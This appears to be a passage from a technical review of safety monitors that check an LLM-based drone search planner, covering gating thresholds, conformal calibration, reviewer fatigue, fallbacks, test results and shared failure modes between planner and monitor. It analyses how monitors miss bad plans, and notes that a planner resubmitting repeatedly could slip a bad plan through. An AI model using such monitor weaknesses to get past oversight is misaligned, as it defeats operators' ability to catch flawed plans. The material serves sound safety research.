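The scores can therefore lead to opposite decisions about the same plan. Suppose a storm reaches the search region. Trail-10 is still the most likely place to find the man, with a ratio to top of 1, but it is on an exposed ridge where the drone has a 0.20 chance of crashing. Lake-5 is sheltered, with a crash risk of 0.02 and a ratio of 0.125. A monitor that requires a 0.9 chance of a safe flight rejects Trail-10 and approves Lake-5. A monitor that requires a ratio of at least 0.5 does the reverse, so if both monitors must approve a plan, the drone searches neither place.

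Keeping the drone on the ground also carries risk, because the man is still out in the storm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) measures harm by how much an action would raise its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), compared with doing nothing, and cautions that a limit on this increase needs separate analysis where doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose the man has a 0.30 chance of dying if no drone flies and a 0.25 chance if one searches Trail-10. The search then lowers the log-odds of his death by about 0.25. A monitor that counts only crashes would still refuse the flight, because the drone has a one-in-five chance of crashing.

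## From scores to decisions: thresholds, human review and fallback

In the storm example, the drone stays on the ground because of two numbers chosen for the gating rule. If the minimum ratio to top had been 0.1 instead of 0.5, Lake-5 would have passed both monitors. If these numbers are badly chosen, even a monitor with a good model will waste batteries or ground drones for no reason.

### The Notre Dame rule

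The Notre Dame rule accepts an area if the rank r and the ratio ρ both reach their acceptance thresholds. Otherwise, it alerts a person if either one reaches a lower alert threshold and rejects the area if neither does.

All four thresholds depend on the normalised entropy H, which measures how spread out the scores are:

H = −(1 / ln n) · Σ q(κ) · ln q(κ)

Here n is the number of areas and q(κ) is the rescaled score of area κ. H is 0 if one area has the whole total and 1 if all areas score the same. Each threshold moves in a straight line from a strict value to a loose one as H rises:

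threshold(H) = strict + H × (loose − strict)

The formula leaves the strict and loose values open, so these are illustrative:

| Threshold | Strict (H = 0) | Loose (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept: rank | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Accept: ratio | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Alert: rank | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Alert: ratio | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With these values, the rule gives the following decisions on the three invented distributions used earlier:

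| Scores | H | Needed to accept | Proposed area | r | ρ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.76 | r ≥ 0.67, ρ ≥ 0.47 | second best | 0.75 | 0.60 | Accept |
| 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 | 1.00 | r ≥ 0.60, ρ ≥ 0.40 | worst | 0 | 0.82 | Alert |
| 0.90, then 99 areas that share 0.10 | 0.17 | r ≥ 0.85, ρ ≥ 0.65 | second best | 0.99 | 0.001 | Alert |

The area that scores 0.30 passes only because the thresholds are now looser. At the strict values, it would fail on both measures, and an operator would have to decide.

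In the nearly flat distribution, the worst area still goes to a person for review, because a rank threshold of 0.60 excludes roughly the bottom 60% of areas whatever their scores.

The alert for the area with a ratio of 0.001 is harder to justify. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues intend the strict alert thresholds to remove weak suggestions before they reach an operator. But an area needs to meet the threshold on only one measure, and this one meets it on rank. With the illustrative values, 44 of the 99 minor areas would trigger an alert, although each has about a thousandth of the total.

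A hard limit would fix this. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) describes a gate that executes a robot's instruction, asks for clarification or rejects it, depending on a weighted total of three risk scores. An instruction to go somewhere that isn't on the robot's map could score 0.9 on one risk and 0 on the others, and its total of 0.36 would lead only to a request for clarification. The gate therefore checks limits on the individual scores first, and rejects the instruction. The Notre Dame rule could also reject any area with a ratio below 0.05, whatever its rank.

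The entropy also depends on how many areas the map contains. If the region in the first distribution gains 95 areas that the man almost certainly couldn't have reached, H falls from 0.76 to 0.26. The ratio needed for acceptance rises to 0.62, so the second area, still at 0.60, now goes to a person. The formula treats the model as much more confident, although the man's location is no more certain than before.

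### Looser thresholds under uncertainty

The rule is most lenient when the model distinguishes least between the areas. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues describe this as a balance between exploitation and exploration. The drones should follow the model when it strongly favours an area, and otherwise have more freedom to try the planner's suggestions.

That makes sense for near-ties. In the nearly flat distribution, searching the worst area instead of the best gives up only 0.04 of the probability, and the clue that prompted the plan could easily outweigh that difference. But when one area has 0.90, searching any other area gives up at least 0.80.

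Accepting nearly tied areas requires loosening only the rank threshold. Their ratios to the best score are close to 1, so they already pass a strict ratio threshold. Loosening the ratio threshold would mostly let through areas that the model rates as clearly worse, such as one that scores 0.30 when the best scores 0.50.

The thresholds also start to loosen too early. In the group's 2025 example where one type of search dominates, with probability 0.65, the normalised entropy H is 0.69, so the 2026 formula would move every threshold more than two-thirds of the way to its loosest value. In the example with four nearly equal types, H is 0.99. A rule that stayed strict until H reached, say, 0.8 would keep the thresholds strict in the first case and loosen them in the second.

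Under the 2025 rule that Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe, when one strategy dominated, a drone could switch to it without asking but needed a person's approval for any other switch. When several strategies were close, the drone could move between them freely but had to notify the operator. In their simulated search for a small girl, a drone found a red hat at the edge of a lake. The find made a water search more likely, but not enough for an automatic switch. The system asked the operator, who approved the change, and a drone then found the girl on the shore.

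The three outcomes of the 2026 rule don't include a notification, which would keep the operator informed without holding up the drone. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues expect people to be more involved when uncertainty is high, because the alert thresholds loosen along with the acceptance thresholds. But looser acceptance thresholds also remove some alerts. With the strict illustrative values, the rule accepts one of the five nearly equal areas and sends four to a person, while with the loose values it accepts two and sends three.

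Uncertainty should make the rule stricter when a wrong plan could injure someone. Suppose a drone has to drop a heavy supply pack through the trees without hitting the missing man. In the nearly flat distribution, each of the five areas has about a one-in-five chance of containing him, so the drone should keep the pack. If one area has a 0.90 probability of containing him, any of the other 99 is a fairly safe place to drop it.

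*The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a paper on the cost of overseeing AI agents, uses this stricter kind of gate. The gate sends a case to a person if there are too few records of similar situations, if the entropy of the next step is too high or if too much money is at stake. A 50/50 choice between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90/10 choice has 0.47 bits. With a limit of 0.8 bits, the 50/50 choice would go to a person, and the 90/10 choice would go only if one of the other two conditions applied.

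A search can also do harm, since wasting an hour in freezing weather may kill the man. The lenient rule is still reasonable when the areas are nearly equal, because refusing the plan would not lead to a much better one. That argument fails if a better area is available, however high the entropy is.

### The mission cost evaluator

The cognition envelope's mission cost evaluator separately checks a search's expected time and battery use against set limits. Suppose a drone has 35 minutes of flight left and must keep 10 in reserve, which leaves 25 for the search and travel. Trail-10 is five minutes away and takes 20 minutes to search, so the round trip would take 30 minutes, five over the limit. The plan then goes to an operator, who might assign the search to a closer drone.

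Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues expect the evaluator to matter most when a drone spots a clue from far away. It also matters more once a clue has raised the scores of nearby areas, because the probabilistic check then approves most plans to search there. They left the evaluator out of their experiments, so they did not measure how many approved plans it would stop.

A fixed time limit can block a search that is worth the time it takes. If Trail-10 has a probability of 0.40 and takes 30 minutes to search, the search covers about 0.013 of probability per minute. If Lake-5 has a probability of 0.05 and takes 10 minutes, the rate is 0.005 per minute. A 25-minute limit would block the Trail-10 search and allow the less efficient Lake-5 search.

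The 2025 version instead weighed the effort of a check against its expected benefit. In one example from Cleland-Huang and colleagues, a drone sees a blurred red object in a tree that might be the girl's hat. Checking it requires a detour of only about two minutes, so the drone does it without asking. If the detour were too long for the likely benefit, the drone would save the picture and location in a queue, and a person or the planning software could then assign the task to any available drone.

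### Setting a threshold from data

The illustrative thresholds are guesses. Engineers can instead choose a threshold using cases where they already know the right answer. Conformal calibration is a way to do this that limits how often the monitor makes one kind of mistake.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that warns test pilots. In the simulation, a pilot pushes the rudder for one second in each direction, in an aircraft whose exact handling is unknown. The manoeuvre is unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration due to gravity. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and scores it by comparing it with earlier simulated runs. A low score means the predicted state is closer to the unsafe runs than to the safe ones.

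To set the threshold, the researchers simulate flights until they have N unsafe ones. They score each of these a quarter of a second before it becomes unsafe and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If ε is the highest acceptable miss rate, the threshold is the score in position

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With 50 unsafe runs and a miss rate of 10%, k is 46, and the monitor alerts the pilot whenever the current score is at or below the 46th-lowest score. If a new flight will become unsafe, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 gaps between and around the 50 scores. Five of those gaps are above the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 5/51, or just under 10%.

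The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even a poor one, as long as the new flight is exchangeable with the calibration flights, meaning that it is like one more random draw from the same source. If the simulator misrepresents how the aircraft handles, the real flight is not such a draw and the guarantee no longer applies. In the researchers' tests, the new flights came from the same simulator, and the miss rate stayed below the chosen level.

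The guarantee covers only misses, so a monitor that raised the alarm on every flight would also satisfy it. The number of false alarms still depends on the quality of the score. A simpler score, based only on the predicted sideways acceleration, separated safe flights from unsafe ones better than the general method did, but the researchers could use it only because they knew the safety limit in advance.

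Guaranteeing a very low miss rate also requires many unsafe cases. With 50 unsafe cases, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee without always raising an alarm is 1/51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing 0.1% would require 999.

The same approach can limit false alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, check a language model's output while it is still being written. A separate verifier scores each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold. With n good calibration cases, they pick the highest threshold that satisfies

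(n / (n + 1)) × (share of good cases flagged) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

For 99 good cases and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them.

This limit holds on average over many possible calibration sets. One set might produce a threshold with 8% false alarms and another a threshold with 2%, and the engineers would not know which they had. A stricter version keeps the rate below 5% for all but a small fraction of calibration sets, which the engineers choose. It needs a threshold that triggers fewer alarms, and usually more data. Schirmer and colleagues recommend it where a single failure would have serious consequences.

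On mathematics problems, both versions kept false alarms within their limits and flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than more complicated monitors did. With false alarms limited to about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong solutions when its signal came from a separate model trained to check mathematical steps, but only about half when it used the generating model's confidence in its own words. This supports taking the signal from a separate model, although this one was also specially trained for the task.

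The method can limit false alarms or misses, but reducing one increases the other. When the researchers limited misses, false alarms were more common for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for an older model that solved 26%. A monitor with a guaranteed detection rate can therefore interrupt a good planner often.

The Notre Dame group could calibrate its rule this way, but the rule has eight settings and the method sets only one number. The group could fix the relative positions of the thresholds and move them all up or down together. Search experts would then label a set of plans as good or bad, and the group would choose the strictest position that stopped no more than the permitted share of good plans.

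Exchangeability would be hard to achieve. Plans from mountain searches in Colorado may not resemble plans for a river in Illinois, and several plans from one search resemble each other too closely to count as separate cases. A new planner would also need a new calibration set, because it would make different mistakes.

### What an alarm is worth

Thresholds can perform much worse on new cases than on the ones used to set them. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that check simulated robot arms for signs of failure. They tuned one monitor to raise false alarms on 5% of successful runs, but the rate averaged 26.5% on held-out data. They didn't use conformal calibration, but their tuning, like that method, relied on new runs resembling the old ones.

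A simpler monitor measures the time since the arm last moved more than a centimetre. The researchers calculated that its alarms weren't worth acting on, although the 7.25% it reached seems close enough to the same target of 5%.

In that test, about 14% of attempts failed, always by running out of time, so there were about 6.3 successes for every failure. The researchers assumed that resetting the robot costs ten times as much as the running time of a typical successful attempt. Stopping a doomed attempt immediately would then save 0.23 resets. Interrupting a good attempt would cost about 1.3, since the robot would have to reset and start again. Even for a perfect detector, the false-alarm rate at which the savings equal the losses is only

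0.23 / (1.3 × 6.3) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8%. Across the two main robot controllers, the figure was between 2.0% and 3.3%.

The real monitor caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, when much of the time was already lost. Its break-even rate was therefore 1.01%, far below the actual 7.25%, and ignoring the alarms would have led to a smaller loss than acting on them. None of the monitors clearly reduced losses with the two main controllers, but one did in three of six tests on deliberately weakened controllers, which failed more often.

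These results depend on what failures and resets cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried several prices for the robot's time, and the simple monitor lost money at every one. But none of the simulated failures broke anything. If a failed attempt could damage the robot or hurt someone, stopping it early would be far more valuable, and a higher false-alarm rate would be acceptable.

Refusing a plan usually disrupts a drone search less than a reset does, because the drone can continue what it was doing. More false refusals are therefore acceptable, as long as somebody has time to review them.

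### Human review and its load

An alert is useful only if the person who receives it examines the plan. The simulated search for the girl used seven drones. If each found a possible clue every ten minutes, the planner would produce 42 plans an hour. If 43% of them went to a person, as happened in one part of the Notre Dame tests, the operator would have a plan to review about every three minutes.

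People soon stop reading approval requests carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitor that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500, and argues that the second is less safe because the reviewer tires and begins to approve everything. A lower threshold can therefore let more bad plans through, even though it sends more of them for review. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of bad plans and a tired one catches 30%. With a low threshold, the monitor might refer 8 of 10 bad plans to the tired reviewer, who would catch about 2. With a higher threshold, it might refer only 5 to the careful reviewer, who would catch 4 or 5.

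*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same pattern in 290 user reports of problems with AI agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31 the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

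According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a central weakness of human oversight. Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. The Notre Dame rule partly follows this advice, but it selects plans by their scores, not their consequences, so a two-minute detour can trigger the same alert as a search that would drain a drone's battery.

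In Cleland-Huang and colleagues' system, the alert shows the operator the picture of the clue, its location, the plan, the planner's reasons and the estimated cost. For a poorly scored area, the monitor's reason for the score would be at least as useful. "Lake-5 is two hours' walk from the last known point" is more helpful than a ratio of 0.125 because the operator can check it, and someone who knows of a footbridge can correct it.

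Even attentive reviewers disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement also limits calibration, because a threshold based on one expert's labels may not suit another's.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests ways to test whether human approval is a real check. An organisation can record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It can also plant proposals with serious errors, which the system blocks from taking effect, and see whether reviewers notice. A search team could do this in training by inserting a plan to search the far side of an impassable river. If operators approved it within two seconds, the alerts would be causing delay without getting the plan checked.

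### Replanning and fallback

Instead of sending a refused plan to a person, the monitor can return it to the planner with a reason. In ProbGuard's results, warning the agent preserved far more completed tasks than stopping it at the same threshold, which suggests that this approach can work well. The reason should contain enough to correct the mistake but not the whole answer. For example, if the monitor reports that Lake-5 is too far to walk, the planner can reconsider what the clue means. If the monitor sends its ranked list of areas, the planner can copy the top one, and the second check will add almost nothing. Engineers also need to limit the number of attempts, because a planner that keeps resubmitting may eventually get a bad plan through.

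When no acceptable plan is available in time, the machine needs a fallback, a simple action it can safely take without the planner. In a search, the drone can continue its current task, return to base or search the area the independent model ranks as most probable. A drone about to hit a tree needs a much faster fallback, like the pull-up manoeuvre in the F-16.

Without a fallback, a check may detect an unsafe plan but not prevent its execution. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) tested planners for a simulated robot that had to reach goals without touching hazards. At each step, a learned safety check determined whether the plan kept the robot far enough from the hazards. If the planner found no plan that passed, the robot carried out one that had failed.

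In the main comparison, 21% of episodes ended in a violation for the safest planner and 58% for the least safe. Depending on the planner, 93% to 98% of the violations came after a plan that had failed the safety check, even though the check used the same learned model as the planner and so was not an independent monitor. Younger names a fallback controller as a natural next step.

A fallback triggered by every failing plan would have to disrupt the robot's task very little. Only about 3% of the steps with a failing plan led to a violation within the next ten steps, compared with 0.04% of the steps with a passing plan. A failing plan is therefore an informative warning, but a robot that stopped and reset after each one would spend much of its time resetting. Slowing down or moving away from the nearest hazard would be less disruptive.

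A fallback can also make things worse. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried a scripted recovery in which the robot arm paused, sometimes lowered and released the object it held, and then drew back before trying again. They counted the failed runs that had some point from which the robot still had at least a moderate chance of success, either by continuing as before or by using the script. With one of the main controllers, the script raised the count from 14 of 66 failed runs to 33. With a weakened version of the same controller, it lowered the count from 50 of 51 to 43. The fallback and the decision about when to use it therefore both need testing with the particular planner the fallback will replace.

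## What the search-and-rescue tests found

The Notre Dame group has tested its planner and monitor together, but only on written scenarios. In each test, the group gave the planner a clue and recorded whether the monitor accepted the planner's proposed search areas, alerted a person or rejected them. No drone, real or simulated, then searched those areas. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues presented the results in April 2026 at CAIN, a conference on engineering AI systems, in Rio de Janeiro.

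The researchers chose written scenarios to save time. A realistic mission in their flight simulator takes from 15 minutes to more than an hour, and they wanted to try hundreds of variations.

### Ten scenarios in five regions

Three team members who had not worked on the planner or the monitor wrote the scenarios. They started from reports of five real searches, each in a different part of the United States, and wrote two scenarios for each region. One followed the report, with clothing and weather invented where the report gave none, and the other was hypothetical. The table shows one scenario from each region, with areas calculated from the published map coordinates.

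| Region | Area | Missing person | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock River, Illinois | 28 km² | Teenage boy in a red shirt and red hat | Red hat floating in the water |
| Kittitas, Washington | 66 km² | Girl aged three, dressed mostly in red | Red mittens on the ground |
| Mesa County, Colorado | 1 km² | Hiker with some experience | Smoke above the trees |
| Pulaski, Arkansas | 30 km² | Boy aged 16, last seen arriving at a church on a bicycle | Brownish knit hat on gravel |
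| Los Angeles, California | 32 km² | Elderly, experienced hiker | Goggles on a rock |

Each scenario had seven variants. In the baseline for the girl, a drone found her mittens. The second variant used a blurred, obscured or damaged version of the clue, and the third replaced it with something irrelevant, such as an old boot. The fourth changed the state of the drones or the mission, and the fifth changed the weather. In these five variants, the clue lay where the person could plausibly have been. The last two moved it far from the person's last known point.

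The researchers ran every variant with the person missing for 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90 minutes, which makes 350 cases.

Some of the nearby clues, such as the mittens in the girl's scenario, were very close. Their coordinates are about 90 metres from where she was last seen. Even a three-year-old could walk that far in a few minutes, so a monitor should readily approve a search there.

### How well the planner recognised relevant clues

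The planner first had to decide whether each clue was relevant. It was right about 57 of 60 clues, or 95%. It recognised 47 of the 50 relevant ones and dismissed all ten irrelevant ones. (Seven variants of ten scenarios would give 70 clues. The two remote variants may have shared a picture.)

The three misses came from two scenarios. In one, a bird flew in front of the camera and hid most of the clue. In the other, the planner did not treat campfire smoke as relevant to the search for a hiker. The researchers think that more written guidance about smoke would fix the second problem.

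Five in six of the clues were relevant, so a planner that called every clue relevant would have scored 83%, which makes the 95% less impressive. The irrelevant clues therefore matter most, but there were only ten. A planner that wrongly accepted a quarter of irrelevant clues would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right.

The irrelevant clues that the paper describes were also easy to dismiss, since nobody searching for a small child would spend long on an old boot or a broken bicycle. A red mitten of the wrong size would be a harder test, as would a purple hat on a trail where many hikers wear purple. The mismatched bicycle that Cleland-Huang and colleagues tried was less clear-cut, and the language model's output about it was contradictory.

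Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues conclude that the planner's own checks are largely sufficient for interpreting clues, and that the monitor is needed later, when the planner decides where to search. This is a reasonable use of limited effort, but it means the monitor cannot correct the only planner errors that these tests identified against a known answer. All three errors were missed clues, and a dismissed clue produces no search plan for the monitor to score. The system does show dismissed clues to the operator, who can review them if there is time.

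### What the monitor did with the plans

The researchers then ran the monitor on plans for the relevant clues. In the first round, the independent model ignored the new clue and used only the last known point, the elapsed time, the terrain and the person's profile:

| Location of the clue | Tests | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the active search | 240 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
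| Far away | 120 | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

The monitor rejected remote plans at about nine times the rate of nearby ones. When the researchers inspected the results by hand, they found three main reasons for low scores: distance from the last known point, too little elapsed time, and barriers such as rivers and cliffs. The model was built to respond to these factors, so the software worked as designed. The thresholds were also moderate enough to produce a mix of verdicts.

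A much simpler program that rejected any area further away than the person could walk in a straight line in the time available might have produced a similar contrast. It would also reject many remote plans and few nearby ones, but it would miss the rivers and cliffs. The value of the Notre Dame model depends partly on how often those obstacles change the verdict. The experiment did not compare the model with a simpler program of this kind.

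It is also unclear how much the verdicts depended on the planner's choices. The planner works from a list of the terrain around the clue. In the girl's scenario, the list contained nine places: the patch of low vegetation where the mittens lay, six patches that touched it, and two other places within ten grid cells, one of them a stream. Whichever the planner picked, the plan was to search near the mittens. Most of the nine would therefore probably score well if the mittens were in a plausible place and badly if they were across an impassable river.

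The difference between the two rows therefore mostly reflects where the researchers put the clue. It doesn't show whether the monitor can distinguish a sensible response to a clue from a foolish one. An easy test would be to run the monitor on areas picked at random from the same list. If it accepted those as often as the planner's picks, its approval would give some information about the clue's location but almost none about the planner's reasoning.

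In the second round, the model was updated with the clue before the monitor scored the plan. Approvals rose in both groups. Again, this is roughly what the design should produce, since the update raises the probability of areas around the clue, and the planner proposes those same areas.

The second round is the better guide to how the system would behave in use. In the group's design, whenever the planner rates a clue as at least moderately relevant, the system updates the model before checking the plan. The 44% rejection rate for remote plans therefore comes from a version of the monitor that the group doesn't intend to deploy.

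The tests also never updated the model with a misleading clue, because the planner had dismissed all ten irrelevant objects. Updating could do the most harm when the planner wrongly accepts such an object. If it accepted a stranger's hat as a clue, for example, the update would raise the score of a plan to search around the hat.

### Why these shares are not error rates

Nobody outside the system judged whether each plan was good or bad. Without that, the same results are compatible with very different monitors.

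In the first round, the monitor accepted 26% of the 120 remote plans and stopped or referred the other 74%. If every remote clue came from the missing person and every plan was a sensible response to it, the monitor should have accepted them all, and its false refusal rate would be 74%. If every clue was a coincidence and every plan wasted battery, it should have accepted none, and its false acceptance rate would be 26%. The truth could be anywhere between these two cases, and the published shares aren't enough to narrow it down.

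Assuming that remote plans are bad is risky, as two of the group's own scenarios show. In one, the boy in Arkansas was last seen arriving at a church on a bicycle. If he left on it again, he could be 5 km away after 20 minutes at 15 km/h, while someone walking at 4 km/h would have covered 1.3 km. A model that assumes he is on foot would give a very low score to a search around his hat 5 km away, and rejecting that search might be a serious mistake.

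The Illinois case has the opposite problem, because a hat floating in a river drifts. At half a metre per second, it travels 1.8 km in an hour, so the boy may be well upstream of it. A monitor could approve a search of the bank beside the hat because the location is easy to reach, although searching upstream would be the better plan. Both examples show that the distance between a clue and the last known point can't be used to judge whether the monitor was right. They don't show that it got these cases wrong in the tests.

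The shares also depend on the thresholds. Lower acceptance thresholds would have raised the 53% without any improvement in the model or the planner.

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues describe the results as a proof of concept, which is fair. Their conclusion goes further, saying that the approach can detect flawed or unsafe decisions. The tests show that it can detect plans that score low under its own model, but the claim still needs evidence that those plans were flawed.

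### How much evidence 360 tests provide

The evidence is weaker than the number of tests suggests, because many of the tests are nearly the same. The 240 nearby tests come from ten scenarios, with 24 tests each. Within a scenario, the variants with a relevant clue seem to share its location. The monitor does not receive the picture, so blurring it matters only if it changes which areas the planner names. A low battery affects the cost evaluator, which the researchers had left out.

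The share of nearby plans accepted would have dropped from 53% to 43% if the monitor had rejected every plan in one scenario where it had accepted them all. A different choice of ten scenarios could easily have produced a change of that size. Testing another 20 searches would give a better estimate of how the monitor would behave in a new region than testing another 20 variants of the same search.

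The planned design had 350 cases, including those with irrelevant clues, but the monitor results cover 360. Six elapsed times would explain the 360, because ten scenarios would then give 240 cases from the four nearby variants with a relevant clue and 120 from the two remote variants. The paper lists only five elapsed times, but the sixth may be the time written into each scenario, such as 180 minutes for the girl. A breakdown by elapsed time would settle this. It would also show whether the 26% of remote plans that the monitor accepted came mainly from the longer times, as they should have.

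Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one monitor with one planner in one kind of task, mostly in simulation, and made no direct comparison with self-critique. They plan to run the full system in simulated missions and then on real drones.

### Running time

The planner averaged 12 seconds per clue on a laptop, with the language model running on OpenAI's servers. The monitor averaged 3 seconds in the smallest region, in Colorado, and a minute in the largest, in Washington.

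A minute is acceptable for this kind of decision because searching a new area takes much longer. Some of the monitor's work, such as processing the terrain and building the first probability map, doesn't require any clues, so a team could presumably do it before take-off.

Hardware may be a bigger obstacle than the delay. The researchers ran the monitor on a server with 26 processors and 159 GB of memory, which a small drone can't carry. The drone would need a radio link to a ground station, or a coarser map that a smaller computer could handle, and the researchers tested neither option.

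### An experiment that would measure both kinds of error

To measure false acceptances and false refusals, researchers need plans that someone else has already judged. Search plans are harder to judge than answers to mathematics problems because, as *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026) points out, real searches rarely have a single optimal decision. Small teams usually agree on priorities among themselves and change them as clues and eyewitness reports come in. Experts asked to name the correct area would therefore disagree a lot about plans that are all good.

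It would be better to assess whether each plan is reasonable. At least three experienced search planners from outside the group that built the system would each receive what was known at the time: the map, the profile, the last known point, the elapsed time and the clue. They would mark the plan as reasonable, unreasonable or too close to call, without seeing the monitor's result or learning where the person was found. Plans they agreed on would count as good or bad. The rest would form a separate group, for which an alert is arguably the right outcome.

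The cases should come from many past searches with good records. They should include some remote clues that are genuine, for instance because the missing person got a lift, and some nearby clues that belong to somebody else. A few of the misleading clues should be convincing enough for the planner to accept, so that the experiment also tests the model after it has been updated with a false clue.

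A competent planner may not produce enough bad plans to test the monitor. Researchers can create more by swapping two digits in a clue's coordinates, removing a detail from its description, or replacing a proposed area with one across a river. They should report results for these artificial errors separately from those for natural mistakes, since artificial errors may be much easier to catch.

The two rates are then simple to calculate:

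false acceptance rate = bad plans accepted / all bad plans

false refusal rate = good plans rejected or sent to a person / all good plans

Alerts on good plans should also be reported separately, because reviewing a good plan for two minutes does less harm than rejecting it outright. An alert about a bad plan helps only if the operator stops the plan, so a full test would need real operators with a realistic number of other tasks.

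The number of bad plans tested limits how precisely the monitor's false acceptance rate can be measured. If the monitor accepts 5 of 50 bad plans, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. If it accepts 30 of 300, the range narrows to about 7% to 14%. Both calculations treat the plans as independent, so the 300 should come from as many different searches as possible. The researchers should also set the thresholds on one group of searches and measure the errors on another.

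The same plans should go through three simpler checks. The first is the straight-line walking rule. The second is self-critique, in which the planner's language model reviews the plan with the same map and travel information that the monitor has. If the language model lacked that information, the monitor might do better only because it had better data. The third check refers plans to a person at random, at the same rate as the monitor, to test whether the monitor's alerts pick out bad plans better than chance.

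A monitor with low error rates might still not help find anyone sooner. To test that, researchers could run complete missions in the flight simulator, with and without the monitor. They could place the simulated person where searchers found the real one, since placing the person according to the monitor's own map would favour the monitor. With 100 past searches, two runs of each and an average of 40 minutes per run, this would take about 133 hours of simulated flight, which could be split among several computers. The main measure would be the time until a drone finds the person, including any time lost while a good plan waits for approval.

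The group has put all its test cases online, so outside experts could begin by labelling the plans for those ten scenarios. Ten searches are too few for precise error rates, but the labels would at least show whether the 44% of remote plans the monitor rejected included many that a search planner would have wanted to fly.

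## How independent the monitor is from the planner

Expert labels would give the monitor's overall error rates, but a monitor with a low error rate can still miss the planner's mistakes if it makes the same ones.

Suppose 10% of plans are bad and the monitor misses 10% of those. Then 1% of all plans are bad and get through. Now suppose half of the bad plans come from a misread clue that also misleads the monitor. If the monitor misses 80% of these and 10% of the other bad plans, the share that gets through is

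0.05 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.045

or 4.5%. Better walking speeds or a better map would barely lower this figure, because a monitor that caught every other bad plan would still let through 4%.

Researchers can easily overlook this problem in testing. If they create bad plans by replacing good areas with poor ones, the monitor still has correct information about the clue, and they will measure a miss rate of about 10%. In use, the monitor would miss 45% of bad plans. To measure that higher rate, researchers have to give the planner and the monitor the same misread clue. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that planners and monitors may share sensors, internal states or clocks, and recommends stating each assumption of independence explicitly and testing systems with degraded information.

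### Reasoning method, evidence and builders' assumptions

A monitor can be independent of the planner in its reasoning method, its evidence or the assumptions of the people who built it.

The planner and monitor have independent reasoning methods if they draw conclusions in different ways. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a failure that occurs without this independence. Three agents running the same family of language model watch over a computer network. All three mistake a brief timeout for a hardware fault and trigger an unnecessary switch to backup equipment. Their agreement is little better evidence than one agent's judgment. The Notre Dame system does well here because its planner interprets clues with a language model, while its monitor calculates walking times and the pull of terrain features.

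A planner and a monitor that use different methods can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same wrong data. In the Notre Dame system, both use the same terrain model. The planner chooses from the model's list of areas around a clue, and the monitor uses the model to calculate travel times. The system also uses the model to estimate the clue's position. If that estimate is on the wrong bank of a river, the planner chooses from areas on that bank, and the monitor raises the probability of those same areas.

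Two programs that share neither method nor data can still share their builders' assumptions. The same research group built the Notre Dame planner and monitor. If its members overestimated how often lost people follow trails, they might give trails too much weight in both the planner's written guidance and the monitor. Using published research on lost people limits this risk but doesn't remove it, since the group chose which research to use. Other members of the group wrote the test scenarios, which makes the tests more independent but not the monitor.

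### How one misreading can count twice

The Notre Dame planner and its monitor are most closely linked through the clue. If the planner grades a clue's relevance "Medium" or higher, the monitor's model can change without anything checking the grade first. The monitor's model therefore depends on an intermediate output of the planner, although Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues describe the monitor as a black-box check on the planner's final output.

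Suppose a hiker dropped the broken glasses on the far side of the river last week. The planner grades them "High" and proposes searching the lake shore. Using the same 70% chance as before that the clue is genuine, the update raises the shore's probability from 0.02 to 0.43 and lowers the near trail's from 0.58 to 0.34. The shore now has the best possible rank and ratio, so the monitor approves the search. An operator might take the approval as a second opinion, but the plan and its score both depend on the planner's judgement about the glasses.

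The misreading can also make the monitor reject good plans, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If the model treated the glasses as certainly his, the shore's probability would be 0.60 and the near trail's 0.24. The near trail's ratio would then be 0.39, so a monitor that required 0.5 would stop a search of the place where he most probably is.

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's evidence may overlap with the language model's and introduce confirmation bias. They propose, but have not yet built, a "meta-monitor" that would assess the quality of the monitor's evidence during the mission. When confidence was low, it would switch to more conservative settings or call in a person.

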